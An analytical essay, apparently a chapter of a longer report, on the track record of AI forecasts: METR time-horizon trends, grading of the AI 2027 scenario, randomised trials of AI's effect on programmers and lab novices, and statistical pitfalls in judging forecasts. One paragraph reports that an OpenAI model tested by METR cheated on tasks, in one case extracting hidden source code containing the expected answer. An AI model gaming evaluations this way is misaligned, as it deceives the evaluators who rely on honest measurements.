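A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the AI system works. AI is typically several times faster than people on tasks it completes. METR compares AI with someone new to a project, such as a freelance contractor. An experienced employee who already knew the code would often finish sooner.

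### Seven months or four

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the doubling time at about seven months over the previous six years. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that it may have shortened to four months in 2024. If the horizon starts at *H* and doubles every *d* months, it reaches *H* × 2^(*m*/*d*) after *m* months. Starting from the five hours or so of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the two doubling times give:

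| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 16 hours | 54 hours |
| Four months | 40 hours | 320 hours |

With a 40-hour working week, the two-year forecasts are a little over one week and eight weeks.

So far the faster trend line has been closer. METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time was about 3.6 months. METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks, so the old and new figures may not be strictly comparable.

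Cotra made a forecast from the same data in January 2026. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 in case growth had sped up, and gave a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March, the forecast already seemed much too low, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours. The November figure lies between the two forecasts.

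### Too few long tasks

Cotra changed the forecast after METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the test was close to saturation. To find the task length at which a system fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the system fails, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that few remained. The human completion times for the longest tasks are also more likely to be guesses. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

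Small choices in the analysis matter more for time horizons near the top of the range. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent systems' horizons by up to 20% and affected older systems less.

METR could not rely on its usual measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it tested in June, because the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating (METR, 2026). It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

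The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. The doubling time would be wrong if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which ErnestScribbler had no data to test.

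The difficulty of a tenfold increase in the horizon also depends on the starting length. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4's horizon is about four minutes, so its successors went through this easier range early on.

### *What 2026 Looks Like*

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, posted *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario for the next five years.

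Its technical forecasts did well. More than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo predicted popular chatbots built on large language models, training runs that cost over $100 million, and systems that solve problems by writing out intermediate steps. He underestimated the pace of progress at the negotiation game Diplomacy, where he expected AI to match human experts in 2025. Meta's Cicero ranked among the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022.

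The forecasts about politics and culture did worse. Kokotajlo expected AI-powered propaganda and censorship to become effective enough to divide the internet into separate ideological territories. That has not happened, and a member of the team behind his later scenario has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than feared. He did correctly predict American limits on chip exports. For the technical forecasts, he could extend existing trends in model size and spending, but nobody had comparable data on propaganda over time.

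### *AI 2027* and its grades

Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this scenario, AI fully automates coding early in 2027, then takes over AI research, and by the end of that year becomes superintelligent, meaning far better than people at almost everything. Kokotajlo considers it more speculative than his 2021 scenario because it follows ordinary trends for only about two years before AI starts to speed up its own development.

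The scenario was also faster than its authors expected on average. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of them, suggests treating it as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. Kokotajlo's median date for the rapid acceleration had already moved to 2028, and others on the team expected it later. Progress somewhat slower than the scenario would therefore match what most of them predicted.

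They grade it with a "pace of progress" multiplier. A value of 1 means progress matches the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means it is half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out. The scenario had the leading company reach $500 billion about two months later, but OpenAI took about six months, so its valuation grew at about a third of the predicted pace.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February, includes these results:

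| Item | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The group concluded that progress was roughly 65% as fast as predicted. It averaged within categories first because seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Without that step, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, estimated that progress was only about a month behind the predictions.

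The grade for time horizons depends on which version of the forecast you use. The 80% horizon had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's model that matched the scenario's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the group originally published, which contained an error. The lower grade is fairer for a track record because readers saw the published curve.

In the August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to 70–90% of the predicted pace and used 75% for their own forecasts. Part of this rise may only reflect their removal of older predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores. Their largest numerical error was on public concern about AI, which hardly rose in the survey they had chosen to track. The scenario also predicted that China would merge its AI projects into one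 national effort by mid-2026, which had not happened.

Three months later, one measure was ahead of the scenario. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level *AI 2027* reaches five months later. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this speedup less than a 4% chance. If METR is right, that forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92.

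All of them now expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, AI will be good enough for a company to prefer it to the best human research team. This is a large change to base mainly on one report about one company. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Why trends often work, and how they fail

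In the 2022 tournament, neither individual forecasters nor the crowd beat a simple rule that extended the trend. Such a rule is unaffected by a forecaster's feeling that the next step must be harder, which may have misled many survey respondents about mathematics. AI progress also depends on things that change slowly, because companies plan data centres and order chips years ahead.

However, a trend line can't show when its slope is about to change. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The slowdown had not appeared by November, when horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year.

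The start date can affect a forecast more than the method does. METR's January 2026 data give a doubling time of about 196 days if the fit includes all models since 2019, and about 89 days if it starts in 2024. Over two years, the slower rate implies 13-fold growth and the faster one nearly 300-fold. The later start uses more relevant data but fewer models, and analysts can't tell a lasting change from one unusually fast year until later. Todd faced this choice of start date in early 2025.

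A trend can also continue after the measure has stopped tracking what people care about. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, and METR scored the tasks in its original set this way. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are especially easy to check and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen work inside AI companies.

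*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a much wider gap. At 80% success, its extrapolated horizons are 33 times those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times those in Google's. The extrapolated horizons come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, rather than from METR's measurements, so some of the gap may be conversion error. But the direction fits METR's results. The November update, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

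Partly for such reasons, the AI Futures Project now prefers to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In August Kokotajlo estimated it at 2, expected the excess over 1 to double every five months, and thought that a factor of 20 would correspond to full automation of coding. For that excess to grow from 1 to 19 takes about 4¼ doublings, or 21 months, which gives spring 2028. This method has a clearer end point than extrapolating time horizons, but its starting point is no clearer. Kokotajlo based his figure of 2 partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff, whose answers averaged 4, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low.

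### The same trends, different conclusions

People who accept the recent data still disagree by a decade or more about what comes next. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the speed-up at Anthropic compounds. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely confirmed METR's findings but thinks people are changing their forecasts too quickly. The findings are about AI automating AI research and don't show that such AI would soon beat experts in every other field, which might require data that is slow to collect. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments caused some of the speed-up.

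The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is among those who changed their minds. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists this change among several reactions to METR's report. A major reason for Patel's change was the speed of progress in mathematics. But computers can check mathematical proofs, so mathematics may be a poor guide to fields where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is right.

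Two weeks later, in a debate on Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of a rapid acceleration that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

Extending METR's trend would not settle this disagreement. A time horizon of one working week in November 2026 would grow to a working year of 2,000 hours by mid-2028 if it doubled every 3.6 months, and by early 2030 if it doubled every seven. Someone with a median of 2040 could accept either date and still doubt that AI with such a horizon could do everyone's job. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead themselves say it is unclear whether any finite time horizon would correspond to fully automating coding, which is only one kind of work.

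## Forecasts of controlled studies of AI's practical effects

Randomised trials can measure how much an AI system helps people with their work, which its time horizon does not show. In these trials, chance decides who gets AI or which tasks they may use it for. If the researchers collect forecasts before anyone knows the result, the trial also tests the forecasters. A trial ends at a set time whatever it finds, so overestimates are as easy to spot as underestimates.

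### METR's trial with experienced programmers

For METR's trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and help improve. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and a typical project had more than a million lines of code.

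Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

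Becker and colleagues also described the study in detail to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and asked them to predict the result. They offered each expert up to $50, or $100 in about a third of cases. The payment fell with the square of the error, a penalty similar to the one in a Brier score.

| | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
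| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

For a task that takes two hours without AI, the economists' forecast implies a time of 73 minutes with AI, the developers' forecast 91 minutes, and the measured result 143 minutes. A forecast of no effect would have missed by 19 percentage points, compared with 43 for the developers' forecast and 58 for the economists'.

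The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI, so they could generally tell which tasks would be long. But they were wrong about whether AI would shorten the tasks, and they were still wrong after finishing them.

This mistaken belief may help explain the slowdown. Nobody had to use AI on the tasks where it was allowed, so a developer who noticed that it was wasting time could have stopped. Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and more writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Some told the researchers that working with AI took less effort, which people could easily mistake for working faster.

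The experts' forecasts were reasonable given the earlier research. Two previous trials had found that AI made programmers 21% and 56% faster, but both used artificial tasks. In the second, programmers built a very basic web server, a task that had probably appeared many times in the AI models' training data.

### Objections to the trial

Sixteen developers is a small sample, and the confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. But even a 2% slowdown would be far from any of the forecasts.

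A more serious objection is that the setting was unusually hard for AI. The developers knew their code so well that AI could add little, and much of what they knew was not written down. Becker and colleagues found moderate evidence that AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best. They warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time. The experts had read about the projects before making their forecasts, so the unusual setting doesn't excuse their error, though it does limit what the trial shows about AI.

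Lack of practice with Cursor does not seem to explain the slowdown. The 44% of developers who had used it before were slowed about as much as the rest, who showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it.

The choice of tasks may also have made AI look less useful. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. The participant could believe that AI had caused a slowdown early in 2025, but found it much harder to believe that the models released a few months later would do so.

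### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

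Becker and colleagues consider these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The work had also become harder to time because developers often did something else while an AI agent was running.

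A reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates a speed-up of about 20% after trying to account for the missing people and tasks. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favour a high figure.

The developers' original forecast of a 24% saving is within the interval for the returning group. The forecast may therefore have been wrong for early 2025 but roughly right for the end of the year, like the company leaders' predictions that came true late. The follow-up is too weak to confirm this.

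People's own reports can't settle the question either. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI had tripled their speed. They thought it had increased the value of their work by less, a factor of 1.4 to 2 depending on the question. For March 2025, when the first trial was under way, the median estimate was a factor of 1.3. The respondents were mostly not the people in that trial and did different work, but METR's staff, who knew about the trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. The median forecast for March 2027 is a factor of 2.5. METR hopes to survey the same people again, but their new self-reports could match that forecast even if AI's real effect were much smaller.

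Some researchers now avoid the problem by giving everyone AI. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a program run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This comparison measures the improvement between the two models, so it can't show whether the forecasts of AI's total benefit were right.

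### Two forecasts in biology

Forecasters have made errors in both directions in biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports predictions by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters of when AI would reach various levels of performance. Most participants expected that AI would first match the best of five teams of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, then found that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey.

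Many participants probably did not know how capable AI already was. An error of five years or more in so short a time can't come mainly from misjudging the speed of future progress, and the institute describes the experts as underestimating current models.

Forecasters made the opposite error about a later trial. Active Site, a nonprofit, tested whether AI helped 153 novices complete three laboratory tasks within eight weeks. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, collected forecasts from 77 people before the results were known.

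| Share of novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist (17 people) | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster (30 people) | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecasts implied that AI would more than double the success rate, but the trial found no statistically significant difference. Only about nine of the 153 novices succeeded, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. At a success rate of 27%, about 20 novices in the AI group would have succeeded, instead of about four.

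The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, even for novices working without AI, perhaps because specialists forget how hard their work is for beginners. The superforecasters' forecasts were the most accurate, but in the 2022 tournament they had done worse than the AI experts, giving lower probabilities to the benchmark results that AI actually achieved. Low expectations of AI would explain both results, so the trial is weak evidence that superforecasters are better at forecasting AI in general.

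### Capability and usefulness

The two biology results are compatible because they measure different things. The troubleshooting test measured how well AI answers questions that experts find hard. The trial measured what beginners could do with AI's help, which also depends on whether they ask the right questions, recognise a bad answer and have the practical skill to follow a good one. Epoch AI cites the troubleshooting study as evidence that experts drastically underestimated how much AI helps people, but the forecasts for that test covered only AI's own performance.

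Similarly, the AI models in METR's study did well on coding benchmarks, but developers worked more slowly when they used them on code they knew well.

Raising every forecast to correct for the caution seen in benchmark forecasts would have improved the forecast for the troubleshooting test but made the forecasts for both trials worse. Lowering every forecast of practical benefit wouldn't work either. The AI Digest volunteers, for example, greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue.

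People also don't always change their forecasts the way they said they would. In the troubleshooting study, the median expert gave a 0.3% chance per year of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI had already matched them when Parry and colleagues asked a different sample a very similar question, but the median answer was still 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% after the forecasters saw the trial's results. The samples and wording differ, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason to be careful with forecasts of what the risk will be if AI gains a particular ability.

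### Recruiters and students

Professional recruiters underestimated AI, the opposite of the mistake METR's developers made. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied about 67,000 applications for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision.

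With AI interviews, job offers rose by 12%, and the share of all applicants who got a job and stayed at least a month was 17% higher. Of the recruiters who answered a survey, 36% had expected job offers to fall and only 15% had expected them to rise. On retention, 48% had expected applicants interviewed by AI to be less likely to stay in the job, and only 13% had expected them to be more likely.

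This case tests forecasting less well than METR's trial, because the firm surveyed the recruiters after the experiment had ended. Many of them had already evaluated AI interviews, and some had made the hiring decisions they were now predicting. Recruiters may also have had reasons to doubt a system that could take over part of their job. Offers rose by only one percentage point, from 8.7% to 9.7% of applicants, so the 49% of recruiters who expected no difference were not far off.

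Experience with AI seems to have helped students estimate its effect more than it helped METR's developers. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, some with AI and some without. A week later, the students who had been allowed to use AI scored 3.9 percentage points higher on a test taken without it. At the end of the experiment, both groups estimated how much AI had changed their scores or would have changed them. The estimates of students who had been allowed to use AI were close to the measured effect, while the other students overestimated it. These estimates were also made afterwards, and they concerned learning rather than work.

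### Do people overestimate AI, or experiments in general?

The errors in forecasts of the METR and Active Site trials may have little to do with AI. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts of research results from 100 projects, 66 of which had known outcomes. On average, forecasters expected larger effects than the researchers found. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the study's field did not help, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. A sensible starting point for any trial of AI is therefore to expect a smaller effect than most forecasters do.

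The average forecast was still quite a good guide to the actual effect, so this is a reason to shrink such forecasts rather than ignore them. Shrinking would not have corrected the forecasts for METR's first trial, because they got the direction of the effect wrong.

AI models can now make these forecasts too. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave several models the published plans of economics studies and asked them to predict the results. All the findings came out after the models' training data ended. The median error of forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect from the other studies. Vivalt did not have people forecast the same studies, so it is unclear whether the model would have beaten them.

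## Why forecasts missed, and what a run of misses can show

Since 2021, forecasters have underestimated benchmark scores more often than overestimated them. Most of the evidence about why comes from forecasters' own explanations. Some wrote these alongside their forecasts, but others wrote them after seeing the results, when it is easy to find a reason for a mistake.

### Percentage points and log-odds

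Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 5% to 12% in a year. A straight-line forecast adds seven points a year and reaches 33% after three more years. In log-odds, the score rose from about −2.94 to −1.99, a step of 0.95. Three more steps of that size give 0.86, which is a score of about 70%.

| Years after the 12% score | Seven points a year | Constant log-odds steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 26% |
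| 2 | 26% | 48% |
| 3 | 33% | 70% |
| 4 | 40% | 86% |
| 5 | 47% | 94% |

Log-odds often work better because a benchmark's tasks differ in difficulty. Typically a few are easy, a few are very hard and most are in between. The same improvement in an AI system therefore adds few percentage points when the system can do only the easiest tasks, many in the middle of the range, and few near the top. Steady improvement produces an S-shaped curve in percentage points but roughly a straight line in log-odds.

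In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues used this idea to forecast benchmark scores. They started with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two AI answers. These ratings have no maximum, and the leading models' ratings had risen in nearly a straight line over time. The researchers extended that line and used an S-curve to convert the ratings into benchmark scores. When they tested the method on past data from 38 models, its typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for an S-curve fitted directly to release dates. They did not test a straight line fitted directly to the percentage scores, and some of their test periods lasted only two months.

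Todd blames thinking in percentage points for some of his low forecasts. But forecasters who use log-odds still have to choose where the trend starts. The record score on FrontierMath was 2% just before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, 24% just after, and about 41% a year later. A straight line in log-odds from 2% through 41% gives about 90% for September 2026, while one that starts from 24% gives about 55%. The actual score was 94%.

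### When log-odds forecasts are too high

On SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark, the AI Digest volunteers forecast 88% for the end of 2025, and the result was 80.9%. The S-curve used by Pimpale and colleagues gave almost the same forecast, 87% for January 2026.

This kind of extrapolation overshoots when the highest achievable score is below 100%, for example because some questions are faulty. Analysts can allow for this by replacing ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) with ln(*p*/(*c* − *p*)), where *c* is the highest achievable score. In the example above, a ceiling of 90% lowers the three-year forecast from 70% to 66% and the five-year forecast from 94% to 85%. The ceiling matters most when scores are close to it, as they already were on SWE-bench Verified.

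The benchmark did have faulty questions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 did not consistently solve and finds serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. If AI could solve none of those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%. Epoch AI doubts that flaws held scores to about 80%, because other analyses found errors in only 5–10% of the questions and the models it tested had together solved 87% of the problems.

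Later scores are also evidence against a fixed ceiling. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) tests many models with the same simple software. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best models at the end of 2025, scored 76.4%, and by September 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 97%. Some of that rise may come from models having seen the answers in training, since OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* says the benchmark had contamination problems.

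The 88% forecast was only a few months early. The reference page *SWE-bench* gives a score of 93.9% for the preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which METR had tested by early May 2026.

Progress was not steady in log-odds either. The record rose by about 0.5 log-odds during 2025, from 71.7% to 80.9%, while the Vals AI scores rose by 2.3 in less than a year. Constant steps in log-odds are a better starting assumption than constant steps in percentage points, but they can still be far off.

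### Faster trends and new methods

Forecasters also have to decide whether a recent burst of progress will last. Todd chose a forecast between the old trend and the faster one, which proved too low, and he gave too little weight to the chance that progress would speed up again.

When two trends point to different forecasts, choosing a number between them can be sensible. METR's data give 13-fold growth in time horizons over two years on the slower trend, and nearly 300-fold on the faster one. Someone who thinks the two equally likely might forecast 60-fold growth, which will be about five times too high if the slower trend holds and about five times too low if the faster one does. It would be a mistake to give a narrow range around 60 that excludes both outcomes.

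New methods cause a different problem, because past data cannot include their effects. Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts in February 2025 based mostly on models that had improved through larger-scale initial training. They warned that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, could make progress faster than they forecast.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Best score at the end of 2025 |
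|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.73 | 1.13 |

The low forecasts for Cybench and RE-Bench fit that warning, but the high one for SWE-bench Verified does not. The difference may also reflect how much effort had gone into each benchmark. Developers had worked hard to get good results on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with simple supporting software and 62.2% with the best available. Pimpale and colleagues note that people had put much less effort into the other two, so scores there could jump without any new model.

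Forecasters can allow for methods that nobody has invented yet by giving wider ranges. Pimpale and colleagues estimated that AI would score 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. AI reached that score about a year earlier than they estimated, but still within the interval.

In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere suspects a more basic problem. Forecasters revise their beliefs by comparing the explanations they have thought of, and in AI the correct one may not be among them. Sempere's example is that observers in general, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, failed to predict the rise of large language models.

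### Old figures and private results

A forecast can get the growth rate right and still be wrong because its starting value is out of date. If something doubles every four months, a forecast that treats a four-month-old figure as current will be half of what it should be. The AI Digest's figure for AI companies' revenue caused an error of this kind. Its survey also listed a SWE-bench Verified record of 55% for several weeks after o3 had reached 71.7%, and Epoch AI found that some respondents relied on the older score. This probably lowered their forecasts, yet the group's median was still too high, so an old figure can hide an error in the other direction.

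Outsiders also lack much of the best evidence. According to Sarma and colleagues, AI companies hold the most informative data on how much AI helps with AI research, including records of code changes and measures of staff productivity. Forecasters outside the companies have to estimate both what AI can do now and how fast it will improve. Most experts in the biosecurity study, for instance, expected AI to match a team of virologists after 2030, but it did so within months.

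### Vague and shifting definitions

Sempere shows that "automation", like "AGI", can mean several things. A company may open a new restaurant with a menu designed for machines without ever automating an existing one. Similarly, portable music players offered a different experience from concert halls rather than automating them. Whether a forecast of "the share of work automated" comes true can depend on how the question writer counts such cases.

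Vague definitions explain little of the forecast error on MATH or Cybench, because the scoring rules were clear. They matter more for forecasts of when AGI will arrive, but Sarma and colleagues find that even people who use the same definition, have similar training and look at the same data disagree substantially.

### Expertise, rewards and feedback

AI researchers know how to build AI systems, but estimating the probability of future events is a different skill. Superforecasters have practised forecasting, but mostly on other subjects. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group's forecasts about AGI.

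Practice on short-range questions may even teach forecasters rules that fail on long-range ones. Sempere notes that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for questions about the next few months but may be a bad one for the next ten years. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is about a two-in-three chance that it won't happen within 20 years. In that case, a forecaster who said 0% every year will have a better record than one who correctly said 2%.

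Long-range questions also give forecasters few chances to learn from their mistakes. Philip Tetlock, whom Sempere quotes, found that the accuracy of experts' political and economic forecasts fell towards chance about five years ahead. A later study of slow-changing political variables found a Brier score of 0.07 for forecasts 25 years ahead, but simply predicting "no change" might also have scored well.

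Forecasting sites generally pay forecasters badly or not at all, so most people do it as a hobby and leave as their careers advance. Metaculus's scoring also rewarded people for answering many questions, which left them less time to research each one. And competing for the best score discourages forecasters from sharing what they know.

Low pay alone can't explain the misses, though. The AI Digest volunteers forecast benchmark results well, while economists who could earn up to $100 each were badly wrong about METR's programming trial.

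### Milestones that arrive surprisingly early

Some apparent misses are not errors. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of ten AI milestones a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by 2040. About two should happen by the end of 2026, well over a decade before the 50% date, while the other eight can't count as late until after 2040. Anyone who looks only at the milestones AI has reached will then see about two forecasts that look much too slow and none that look too fast.

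Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 random events and a forecaster who knew the exact chance of each. The forecasts looked too low whenever Lehmann checked them before all the deadlines had passed, but were almost perfectly calibrated afterward.

Lehmann found the same bias in real forecasts. Of 2,018 yes-or-no questions that Metaculus had resolved by August 2024, 35 had deadlines still in the future. These could only have resolved early because the event had happened. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. Including these 35 questions raised the apparent frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. The effect was small because only 1.7% of the questions had resolved early, but in a list of AI milestones reached so far,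 most of the forecasts may have resolved early.

The simplest remedy is to leave out every question whose deadline has not passed, including those with a known answer. Metaculus corrects for the bias in its public track record. But deadlines can be far off. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California, which can't be fully checked until 2038. Lehmann prefers to ask forecasters from the start for a probability for each year, so that analysts can score the years that have passed.

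The bias affects questions about dates, such as the AI Impacts surveys' milestones and the expert panel's forecast about a Millennium Prize problem. It also affects forecasts of a record score in 2030 if they are judged now. It does not affect forecasts of a score on a fixed date that has passed. The low forecasts for MATH in June 2022 and Cybench at the end of 2025 were therefore real errors, and so was the high forecast for SWE-bench Verified.

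A date forecast can still provide evidence before its deadline if analysts count the milestones AI has not reached as well as those it has. If the forecasts for the ten milestones above were right and the milestones were unrelated, there would be only about a 3% chance of five or more happening by the end of 2026. That result would be a good reason to think the forecasts were too low.

### Five misses or one?

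But AI milestones are usually related. If one advance would be enough to reach all ten, they would all happen together 20% of the time, even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated.

Benchmark scores also have a common cause. Ruan and colleagues found that a single underlying factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' scores. Pimpale and colleagues cite this finding and used the same factor in some of their forecasting methods.

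A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *n* forecast errors have an average correlation of *ρ* with each other, their average is only as informative as this many independent errors:

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

Five benchmarks with a correlation of 0.8 count as about 1.2 independent ones, and a hundred at the same correlation would count as fewer than 1.3. If the correlation were 0.3, five would count as about 2.3.

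The right value of *ρ* for AI forecasts is uncertain. Benchmark scores can be correlated even when the forecast errors are not, and in 2025 the errors on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified went in opposite directions. Five misses therefore count as somewhere between one and five independent misses, probably closer to one when a single new model caused them all.

Forecasts for different years and subjects add more evidence than extra benchmarks do. But even an unbiased forecaster who is equally likely to be too high or too low in any year will be too low three years in a row one time in eight. Analysts can also group similar questions before averaging, as the AI Futures Project did when it graded *AI 2027*, so that a subject with many questions doesn't dominate the result.

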